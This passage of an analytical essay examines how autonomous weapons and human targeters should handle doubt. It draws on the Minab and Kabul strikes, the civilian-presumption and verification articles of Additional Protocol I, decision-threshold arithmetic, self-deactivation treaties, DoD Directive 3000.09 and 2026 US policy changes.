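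A long target list increases the danger, as repeated encounters did for the munition with a damaged camera. Even if each of 1,000 targets has a 0.999 probability of being correct, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63 per cent. Intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders can each check a target carefully and still repeat the same error if they all rely on the same record.

An age limit would have caught the Minab record even if no one doubted it. The limit can be calculated from the engagement threshold. If a false engagement is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 0.909, and under the 2 per cent assumption a record falls below it after 4.7 years. If a false engagement is a hundred times as bad, which seems more appropriate where the building could be a school, the threshold is 0.990 and the record falls below it after six months. One limit for every kind of target would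 be crude, because the real rate of change would differ between, say, a runway and a two-storey building on the edge of a town.

What happens when a target entry expires matters as much as the expiry date. If CNN's sources are right, the system behind the Minab strike already had something close to an age limit, an alert that people could bypass. An alert leaves the target on the list unless somebody acts, so haste can lead to a false engagement. A stricter system would remove the target unless somebody rechecked it, and haste would then lead to a missed engagement instead. Commanders who wanted to cripple Iran's forces before they could respond would object to losing targets this way, but one building on a list of more than a thousand could probably have waited a day. Commanders could restore the occasional urgent target under their own name, with a reason.

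The usual way to renew an expired record is to observe the target again shortly before the attack. At Minab, it would probably have been enough for someone to look at one current satellite image and ask what the building was for. If each check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or ten hours each for fifty analysts. That is a serious burden in the last days before a war, though a smaller one if analysts check only the expired records.

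When people may walk into the target area, a fresh look serves to check whether anyone has arrived. In Kabul, the number of people in the courtyard changed in the last two minutes, though the building's function did not. Said excused the strike cell partly because a viewer had to be "no kidding looking for it" to find the child. That is a good argument for giving one person the sole task of looking for people, as Just Security also suggests. An autonomous weapon could similarly have a separate detector that searches for people and can stop the attack however well the vehicle matches its target profile. The detector would have to keep working until the weapon can no longer turn away.

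### A reviewer who tries to disprove the identification

An age limit or a new picture does not remove confirmation bias, which occurred in Kabul even though all the footage was new. Said's red team comes closer to a remedy, if its members do more than express general scepticism. If a reviewer only asks whether the strike team is sure, the team will usually say yes. It would be more useful to make the reviewer write down the best innocent explanation and an observation that would distinguish it from the hostile one.

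In Kabul, the innocent explanation was that a man was running errands for an office. If so, the building where the car spent half the day should be an office, the passengers should be colleagues, and the last stop should be a home with a family in it. Each prediction could be checked, and the strike cell had hours to check the first. The hostile explanation, by contrast, had become so flexible that almost any route through the city fitted it.

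The reviewer needs to see the footage before reading the team's labels, because someone who has read "explosives loaded" will have trouble recognizing water containers. The reviewer also needs the authority to impose a short delay. Otherwise, the team can record the objection and fire anyway. Delay can be dangerous when the threat is real, as it was for USS Stark, whose crew failed to respond in time. The length of the delay could therefore depend on how quickly the situation is changing, with a long hold for a fixed building, a few minutes for a parked car and none for a missile in flight.

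Reviews by the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, assessing who might be present and developing less risky ways to strike. Bloomberg's sources could not tell whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. With a review, someone whose job was to look for civilians would at least have looked at the site.

After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that searches the underlying intelligence for factors that would disqualify a target, according to a person familiar with the work, who said it had already caught some anomalies. The function does the job of a reviewer assigned to disprove targets, and it can check a thousand of them without the fatigue a human reviewer would face. But it can search only the data in the system, so it would need a connection to the separate system that stored the analyst's 2019 note about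 Minab to use that note.

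## What the law of armed conflict requires when there is doubt

UN investigators found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify its target at Minab. The duty they applied appears in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and several of the treaty's articles deal with attackers who are unsure what they are looking at.

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether the person is one. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, is being used for military action, Article 52(3) requires them to presume that it is not. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. An object is a military objective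 if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack would be disproportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

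These duties correspond to the responses open to the munition over the road.

| Duty | Response | What the munition would do |
|---|---|---|
| Presume civilian status, Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | Abstention | Leave the truck alone |
| Verify the target, Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Further observation | Make a lower pass behind the truck |
| Suspend the attack, Article 57(2)(b) | Delay | Wait until the truck drives away from the low shape |
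| Cancel the attack, Article 57(2)(b) | Abstention for one target, mission termination for all of them | Break off the dive, or disarm if it is over the wrong road |

None of these articles mentions ending a mission. But if the reason for cancelling one attack applies to every attack the weapon could still make, cancelling them all amounts to ending the mission.

Article 52(3) fits the truck imperfectly because it covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, and the truck may be a rocket launcher. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) treats it as self-evident that doubt can rule out attacks on other kinds of object too. The low shape beside the truck comes under different rules because it is not the intended target. If it may be a person, that person must be presumed a civilian under Article 50(1), and their likely death counts under the rule of proportionality.

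"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The considerations Sari lists include the danger to friendly forces from collecting more information and the other demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft. A second pass over a parked truck is usually feasible, but a ship's crew with a missile seconds away may have no time to check anything. The drafters rejected a proposal to require attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a target correctly, because several governments thought an absolute duty was unrealistic. An attacker who makes every feasible check and is still wrong has therefore complied with the duty to verify.

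### Who is bound, and by what

The United States, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not ratified the Protocol. The legal duties at Minab therefore came from custom, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that custom binds the United States to the principle of distinction (attacking only military targets) and the rule of proportionality. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the precautions in Article 57 are generally custom too, although the United States disputes the one about choosing between equally useful targets.

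The presumption of civilian status is less settled. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law discusses doubt only in commentary, not in a separate rule. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law on cyber operations, accepts the presumption for people as customary law but records disagreement about whether the presumption for objects is too. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine included a presumption for objects but none for people. The disagreement about objects matters for weapons that target vehicles, because most of the doubt they encounter would be about objects.

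### The US Law of War Manual

For years the US Department of Defense rejected the presumption of civilian status. The 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual quoted Articles 50(1) and 52(3) and then asserted that in customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" (quoted in the Lieber Institute's *A Commentary on the Amendments*, 2023). The department worried that a presumption would encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep military targets apart from civilians, and that irregular fighters would exploit it. This worry resembles the fear that an enemy could protect a road from attack by jamming a cautious weapon's sensors. Even so, the department already forbade attacks on merely speculative grounds. Schmitt and Schauss thought the department was wrong about customary law.

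On 31 July 2023 the department reversed its position. The Lieber Institute's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* quotes the new text, under which commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also added a section on feasible ways to verify a target. According to Sari, the first is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information used to identify the target, which was the check needed for the outdated database entry on Minab.

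Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. The Lieber Institute's *A Welcome Change to the Presumption of Civilian Status* argues that the revision reflects American practice more accurately and brings the department's reading of the law into line with that of close allies. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, considers the legal change significant but thinks it created confusion about how to implement it. The quoted wording gives some grounds for confusion because it makes protection the starting point but does not specify how strongly the information must "indicate" a military objective before the protection ends. A commander who believes there is a 60 per cent chance that a launcher is present could argue that the information indicates a military objective.

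The Department of Defense promised to keep updating the Manual, and in August 2026 Sari was still citing the July 2023 edition. The Pentagon has also revised its joint targeting doctrine, a separate document on how American forces choose targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the unreleased version, approved in April 2026, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and includes new material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Such doctrine cannot reduce a legal duty, but it can change who can notice a reason for doubt.

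### How much doubt is enough

The Protocol does not define doubt. At the conference that drafted it, delegates rejected an Australian proposal to presume that people were civilians until their status was "otherwise established". They also rejected a Belgian and British proposal to end the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that someone was about to commit a hostile act.

States and experts have since adopted different standards, which Sari and Schmitt and Schauss compare:

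- The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol calls for more information even if the doubt is slight.
- Britain gives people the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.
- Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely lawful than not.
- France and Spain require reasonable certainty.
- The United States requires an honest belief, held in good faith, that rests on more than speculation.
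- A group of experts on air and missile warfare asked whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same situation hold fire.

If there is a 0.8 probability that the truck is a launcher, Norway's standard permits an attack and the French and Spanish standard probably does not. Whether the British standard permits one depends on whether a one-in-five chance that the truck is not a launcher counts as substantial. The reasonable-attacker test cannot be applied without a description of the situation. This makes it less useful for predicting what a court would decide, but it is an advantage if the right answer varies with the situation.

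The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because the ICRC's "slight doubt" concerns when to seek more information. Schmitt and Schauss accept that attackers may fire despite some doubt, but they argue that an attacker with more than speculative doubt must keep using feasible means of checking, even after the target has passed the test for attack. A low level of doubt therefore requires another look, while a higher level forbids firing. At a probability of 0.95, the munition is above the model's engagement threshold of 0.909, but it must still make another pass first if it can do so safely.

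### A formula for confirming a target

Schmitt and Schauss think the acceptable level of doubt should depend on what is at stake. They express their test for confirming a target as

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm).

V(effect) is the military value of what the attack should achieve and P(effect) is the probability of achieving it. V(harm) is the harm done if the target turns out to be civilian, and P(harm) is the probability of that harm. Two of these terms break down further:

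- P(effect) = P(right target) × P(kill) × N
- P(harm) = P(wrong target) × P(kill)

P(kill) is the probability that the weapon destroys what it is fired at. N measures how closely that destruction is connected to the effect the commander wants.

The source's example is an insurgent commander who may be inside a building. The numbers here are invented because the source gives none. Suppose that disrupting the group's command is worth 50, that destroying an ordinary house with people in it counts as 100, and that the bomb has a 0.7 chance of killing whoever is inside. Live video of the commander going in gives a 0.9 probability that the target is right, and N is 0.8 because the group would struggle to replace its leader. The target passes because the left side, 50 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 25.2, is greater than the right side, 100 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 7.

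| Situation | Probability of right target | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live video of the commander | 0.9 | 25.2 | 7 | Passes |
| An informant's report, several days old | 0.4 | 11.2 | 42 | Fails |
| Live video, but the group would soon find a new leader (N = 0.1) | 0.9 | 3.2 | 7 | Fails |
| Live video of an ordinary fighter (effect worth 5) | 0.9 | 2.5 | 7 | Fails |

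Three of the four cases have the same 0.9 probability, but only one passes. This is the main reason Schmitt and Schauss reject a fixed percentage. A threshold of 0.85 would allow the attacks on the ordinary fighter and the replaceable leader, while a threshold of 0.95 would block the attack on the important commander. They also argue that no single figure matches how armed forces make these decisions, and that the rule of proportionality already requires weighing military advantage against civilian harm case by case. An attack that passes this test is not automatically lawful, because the commander must still consider proportionality, including harm to the people next door, and take feasible precautions.

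Because P(kill) is the same on both sides here, it cancels out, and the formula reduces to the earlier model's engagement threshold, with F equal to V(harm) and M equal to V(effect) × N. The threshold is 100/140, or 0.71, for the important commander and 0.96 for the ordinary fighter. P(kill) does not cancel when it differs between the two sides. For example, a bomb chosen for a hardened bunker might have a 0.5 chance of destroying one but a 0.9 chance of destroying an ordinary house, which would raise the threshold for the important commander to 0.82.

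The formula also sets a troublingly low threshold for valuable targets. If disrupting the group's command were worth 500, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and an attack could pass even if the building was four times as likely to be an ordinary house. Schmitt and Schauss accept that a very valuable target may justify a significant chance of misidentification, and they exclude only speculation. Adil Haque would always require a reasonable belief, based on decisive evidence, that the target is lawful, and would require more certainty for less valuable targets. Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law. But his minimum fits Articles 50 and 52 better, because a presumption of civilian status gives little protection if an important enough target can override it.

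Schmitt and Schauss offer their formulas as a way of thinking and warn readers not to calculate with them. A commander can follow that advice, but a weapon that compares its confidence with a threshold needs a number. Their argument does imply that using the same threshold for every target type on a mission would usually be wrong.

### Verification that continues after launch

Sari divides the duty to verify into four tasks: gathering information about the target, judging how reliable that information is, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and individuating it, which means establishing that this particular object is the one that meets the description. If the weapon chooses its own targets, the fourth task cannot be finished before launch because there is no particular object to check yet. The duty therefore continues until the weapon has found one.

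Military manuals support this reading. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere, and requires commanders to keep reviewing their target lists. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, the duty continues after a target is put on an approved list. The Norwegian manual also requires attackers who lose sight of a person they mean to attack to identify that person again.

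How much of the target identification a weapon does depends on its design. Harpy does little, because it searches for the emission that defines the category of target people approved before launch. Sari compares it with a hypothetical weapon based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets from images. The hypothetical weapon would search for several kinds of vehicle and rank what it finds, using learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. A tarpaulin over a load of pipes may have those visual features without having any military function.

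In Sari's account, the ICRC instead holds that people must make the legal judgements when they activate the weapon, because only people may make them. Those judgements must cover every strike the weapon could carry out, over the whole area and period, which is why the ICRC wants limits on targets, area and duration. Sari replies that if people must complete the whole duty before launch, and part of it cannot be completed by then, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe.

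The ICRC could answer that the law requires only what is feasible, so a person who has done everything feasible at launch has complied. That answer works if nothing more can be learned after launch, but not if the weapon's camera will later provide better evidence, because using that evidence is feasible. Sari would allow a machine to perform all four tasks if it can verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. But if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to verify requires their involvement, other things being equal.

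### Wood's defence of autonomous weapons

Nathan Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the principle governs how people use weapons. He thinks critics are wrong to apply it to the weapon itself, since a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a cleaner either. A weapon that sometimes confuses tanks with construction machinery may be lawful to use in some places but not others, and the commander has to know which. Where fighters look like civilians, Wood thinks the law often requires forces to hold fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting. Object recognition could detect some forms of direct participation, such as pointing a weapon at friendly troops, but others, such as acting as a lookout, are much harder to detect.

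In Wood's main example, an enemy command centre in a city contains soldiers and between five and ten civilians. The attacker can drop a bomb that kills everyone inside or send in an armed drone that picks out uniforms and weapons. The drone will probably kill three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood assumes the command centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. On these assumptions, the attacker must use the drone, because the law requires feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm.

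A critic may object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone aims at the cleaner. Wood answers that the drone is not an agent. After launch it only "executes processes", so any breach must lie in the human decision to deploy it, and the person who deployed it directed it at the command centre.

This conflicts with Sari's reading. If the duty to verify applies to each person or object that the weapon selects, then the cleaner is one of the targets and Article 50(1) protects the cleaner individually. An expected error rate of three to five people does not resolve the doubt about whether this person is holding a mop. Sari's reading fits the text better, because the article refers to doubt about whether "a person" is a civilian, and the drone, unlike the bomb, can respond to the difference. But applying it strictly could lead the attacker to use the bomb instead, which would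 kill more people. A better solution, if it is feasible, is to make the drone hold fire whenever it is unsure what someone is carrying. Wood's comparison leaves out that option and the option of having an operator approve each shot.

Wood is right that a machine cannot owe a legal duty. The people who send it remain responsible, but if the launch is their only relevant act, they have to prepare beforehand for whatever may happen after it.

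### A machine that cannot register doubt

Some lawyers think such advance provision is impossible. Damian Copeland, whose view Sari discusses, points out that some of the rules use words such as "recognise" and "doubt", which describe human thinking. He argues that a state may therefore require people to carry out or directly control the functions those rules govern. Sari replies that the presumption prescribes what must happen when the evidence is too weak, whether a person or a machine applies it. A weapon that holds fire below a set level of confidence complies with the rule as long as a reasonable commander would accept that level.

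Sari's reply works for a blurred picture that produces a low score. It is less convincing for an out-of-model object, such as drilling equipment that the classifier confidently labels a launcher. A reasonable observer would hesitate, but the score is high, so the presumption has no effect even though the software applies its threshold perfectly. So one version of the claim that a machine unable to register doubt cannot discharge the duty is sound, whether or not machines think. If a weapon's confidence stays high where a reasonable attacker would hesitate, the people using it cannot rely on its threshold to satisfy Articles 50 and 52. They would have to keep the weapon away from such objects or give it another way to detect them.

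A weapon with only two outputs, "target" and "not target", can comply with the presumption by flying past doubtful objects. But if it fires at everything above its threshold when a second look is feasible, its users have not done everything feasible to verify the target.

### Can a decision before launch be enough?

Trumbull imagines a munition that recognises 99 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. On a road with ten buses for every armoured vehicle, it would attack about as many buses as armoured vehicles. If there were ten armoured vehicles for every bus, about 99 per cent of its attacks would be on armoured vehicles. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the proportion of attacks that fall on buses depends on when and where the commander uses the munition. Trumbull suggests keeping it at least 500 feet from schools,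 using a smaller warhead where civilians may be near, and launching at night, when any bus would probably be empty.

Now suppose the commander launches at midnight, and at two in the morning the local authorities start evacuating a village in school buses. The decision to launch was reasonable, but the facts it relied on have changed. According to Sari, the ICRC's draft treated the people who launch an attack separately from those who plan it because earlier observations might be wrong or circumstances might have changed. A pilot near the target could notice the children and turn away, but with an autonomous weapon there may be no person in that position.

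Before launch, a commander can still plan for changes that the weapon can detect, such as the radar shutdown that makes Harpy break off. The commander can also make other changes unlikely during the mission by keeping it short. If the chance that an evacuation begins is 1 per cent in any hour, it is about 0.3 per cent over a twenty-minute flight but 21 per cent over twenty-four hours. This supports the ICRC's call for limits on duration, whether or not one accepts its view that people must make every legal judgement.

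Neither method helps if headquarters learns of the evacuation but cannot reach the munition. It has then "become apparent", at least to someone, that the attack may hit civilians, and Article 57(2)(b) requires cancellation without adding "if feasible". The longer a munition flies, the harder it is to defend by comparing it to an artillery shell, which nobody can recall either. Trumbull notes that conditions can change during the flight of any long-range weapon, but a shell is in the air for a minute or so, while a loitering munition may fly for hours.

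Another difficulty arises if the commander never hears about the buses. The law judges people on the information reasonably available to them. In Wood's example, an infantryman in a trench can see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, but a pilot overhead cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. By the same reasoning, it might require less of a commander who launches a weapon and receives no pictures from it, which would give armed forces an incentive not to collect information.

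The duty in Article 57(2)(a)(ii) to take feasible precautions in choosing a weapon limits that reward. Unlike some weapons rules, Article 57 does not require a recall link or a self-destruct device, but a commander who had a munition with a working link and chose one without it would need a military reason, such as enemy jamming. Sari cites the legal scholar William Boothby's stricter view that the attacker should send a crew if a crewed mission can meet the duty to verify and an autonomous one cannot.

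## Rules that make a weapon stop, ask or disarm itself

Several treaties on particular weapons require them to disarm themselves, although Article 57 does not. The first was Hague Convention VIII of 1907 on naval contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had kept sinking fishing boats and merchant ships after the fighting ended. The convention allows a navy to lay drifting mines only if they become harmless within an hour of leaving its control. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. Governments whose mines could not do this promised to convert them as soon as possible.

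A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has a similar rule for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter over land. At least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up called self-deactivation, which disables it when a component such as its battery runs out. After 120 days, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work. So if 100 mines in 1,000 fail to destroy themselves, the back-up has to stop 99 of them. A mine that needs its battery to explode becomes safe if the battery dies early, whereas the power failure on the Tornado over Kuwait made a friendly aircraft look like a missile.

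The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Some anti-tank artillery shells open above the target area and release two submunitions, which spin as they fall so that their sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. If a submunition detects something that matches its profile of an armoured vehicle, it fires at it. If it finds no match, it destroys itself, and if self-destruction fails, its battery runs down. Some loitering munitions also destroy themselves if they run low on fuel without finding a target.

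### What a time limit can do

These rules limit how long a weapon stays dangerous, but they do not make it better at telling civilians from soldiers during that time. A scattered mine reacts to a child's foot just as it does to a soldier's throughout its permitted 30 days. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that a civilian steps on it, the chance of a civilian casualty is 26 per cent over 30 days, and would be 97 per cent if the mine stayed active for a year.

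Unlike a classifier, a timer does not have to recognise anything. It therefore works equally well when the weapon meets an out-of-model object, and engineers can test it without guessing what the weapon will encounter. The drawback is that a minefield with a 30-day timer will be inactive if the enemy arrives on day 31.

Many governments decided that a time limit on mines was not enough. Most countries have joined a separate 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. Several countries bordering Russia have recently left it because they want mines for defence.

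Of the five criteria, the requirement that a submunition detect a single target object comes closest to a rule about judgement. But it sets no standard of accuracy and does not specify what the object must be, so a submunition that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle could still meet all five.

### Directive 3000.09

The main U.S. policy on stopping an autonomous weapon is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a first version from 2012. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It excludes mines, which have been required to disarm themselves for longer than any other weapon. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system",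 according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive requires testing and training that give "sufficient confidence" that, among other things, a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other relevant limits its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The 2012 version mentioned time but not area, and required the weapon only to "seek" that input.

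Suppose a commander lets the munition over the road attack launchers along ten kilometres of it until noon.

| Situation | Does the clause apply? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher will leave the permitted stretch before the munition can hit it | Yes | Break off or ask |
| It is 11:59 and the attack would take three minutes | Yes | Break off or ask |
| Jamming leaves the munition unsure whether it is over the right road | Probably, since it may be outside its area | Break off or ask |
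| A tarpaulin hides what would identify the truck | No | Nothing |
| A shape that may be a person is next to a launcher | Only if the commander set a limit that covers it | Nothing, without such a limit |

Breaking off is abstention if the munition still has time to look for another target, but mission termination if it happens at noon. Asking is deferral, and the weapon must get an answer, so it cannot treat an operator's silence as permission. A weapon without a radio link can only break off. The clause does not specify a fallback state, so the designers must decide what the munition does next.

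The last two rows of the table show the main gap. An attack on the half-hidden truck at eleven in the morning would end within a minute, inside the permitted area and well before noon. It would therefore match the commander's intentions in every respect the clause lists, even if the truck belonged to a farmer.

A commander could close part of this gap by setting limits under the phrase "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". For example, a mission order could forbid attacks when the probability that the target is a launcher is below 0.95 or when an unidentified object is within 50 metres. The munition would then have to break off the attack or ask an operator. But the directive does not oblige commanders to set such limits, and a weapon can apply them only if it can make the necessary measurements. The probability limit also would not prevent an attack on drilling equipment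 that the classifier confidently mislabelled as a launcher.

Other parts of the directive address doubt only indirectly and don't specify what the software should do with a confidence score of, for example, 60 per cent. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the people who use the weapon must follow the law of war, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Before development begins, senior officials must check that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", to a degree consistent with what the commander and operator intend.

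A weapon can also stay within its limits after the reason for the attack has disappeared. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm launched at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. According to the article, it is unclear whether the swarm may now search for individual tanks, even within boundaries set by a commander. The operator selected a formation that no longer exists, and the time-and-area clause does not cover that change. The Pentagon could require the swarm to ask the operator again when a selected group breaks up.

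### What counts as acceptable risk, and how to test it

The directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which it defines broadly enough to include jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". But it says that minimising them "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives.

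This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires would otherwise be the safest possible design. But the directive gives no number for an acceptable level, whereas the 1996 mines protocol specifies one live mine in 1,000. The directive leaves work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" to an under secretary's research programme, so someone else must still choose the ratio of F to M in the earlier model.

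The written rules require testers to use realistic conditions and assume an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. Any new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. For example, if engineers added a state in which the munition waits for an operator's answer, testers would have to check how it enters and leaves that state. Poor planning for how launchers would leave standby contributed to the second Patriot shooting in 2003.

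Testing whether a weapon stops at a boundary is laborious but straightforward. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails to stop in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, many of which they can run in simulation. Testing how it handles doubtful objects is harder because testers have to choose the objects, and the ones they think of are less likely to be the ones that cause trouble in a war.

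Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against urgent attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people. Failing to fire can do the most harm in these cases, but experience with Patriot suggests that supervision may be weaker in practice than on paper. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules or the duty to break off or ask.

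### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that.

The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A recall command would satisfy that definition, and so might an operator who can watch a screen and intervene. The definition does not require a weapon to stop by itself. The memorandum also forbids leaving any company or adversary able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, so any recall link would have to be secure against the enemy and out of the manufacturer's control.

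The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, and an Outlook India overview that autumn still presented the existing directive as American policy. An unpublished revision may exist. Even under the existing directive, the Pentagon disclosed little about which weapons it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

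Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He valued the existing directive partly because it limits where weapons operate and allows for their termination, and he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country to get that country's government to expel American forces. If he is right, a weapon that holds fire when its sensors disagree protects the American military presence as well as bystanders.

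Congress may put some of these safeguards into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require a way to intervene in or terminate a weapon's operation, fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because a weapon that almost attacks a bus and then breaks off causes no casualties to investigate. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate text may not make it into the final law.

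The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not release suggests how officials were thinking before the order. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it says that fast-moving wars and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

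The doctrine also expects AI to corroborate data by quickly comparing several sources, which would reduce doubt. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Such a check might have caught the school in Minab. It would take seconds, so it would barely slow operations unless it found a problem.

### What ten AI projects reported

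A weapons programme may not follow the rules written for it. On 14 October 2026 the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six officials had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

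Ten projects out of 300 are too few to support an estimate for the rest. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons. Identifying a risk may also be a sign of good work. The principles come from a 2021 memo that the GAO's Alissa Czyz distinguished from a binding instruction, so departing from them is not the same as breaching Directive 3000.09.

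The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because commanders cannot recall munitions that share a software defect until somebody notices the defect. The directive requires monitoring for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests, but someone has to be assigned to do it. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and clarify responsibilities, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

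### The case for speed

Hegseth argued in a January 2026 speech that the national security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". According to the presidential memorandum, America's competitors have continued to field autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, arguing that war was changing faster than the process that supports it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports the announcement and notes that drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

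The project preparing the command is meant to develop a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, with a path to the new command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An internal memo has since set nearer deadlines, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

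There is a serious argument against delaying a weapon's deployment. A weapon that arrives a year late misses every target it could have hit that year, and soldiers may die doing the work it would have done. In the directive's own language, safety cannot mean never engaging. An old rule may also keep a better weapon out of use while soldiers kill with a cruder one.

But Hegseth's argument is about how long it takes to buy and field a weapon, while the targeting doctrine also covers how long a weapon takes to fire. The duty to break off or ask hardly affects firing time, because a munition within its limits can attack without asking anyone, and one that has strayed outside them was not permitted to attack anyway. The need to field weapons quickly is a better argument against long tests and repeated approvals than against this duty.

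Testing can be weighed like another look at a target. Suppose a month of extra tests would postpone 100 flights, each with a one-in-ten chance of destroying a launcher. With M at 10, the delay loses 100 units. Suppose also that the weapon has a 20 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would cause one false engagement in every 50 flights, and that commanders would notice it only after 500 flights. With F at 100, the expected loss from the defect is 200 units. If the tests had an 80 per cent chance of finding the defect, they would prevent 160 units of expected loss, more than the 100 lost to the delay, so they would be worth running.

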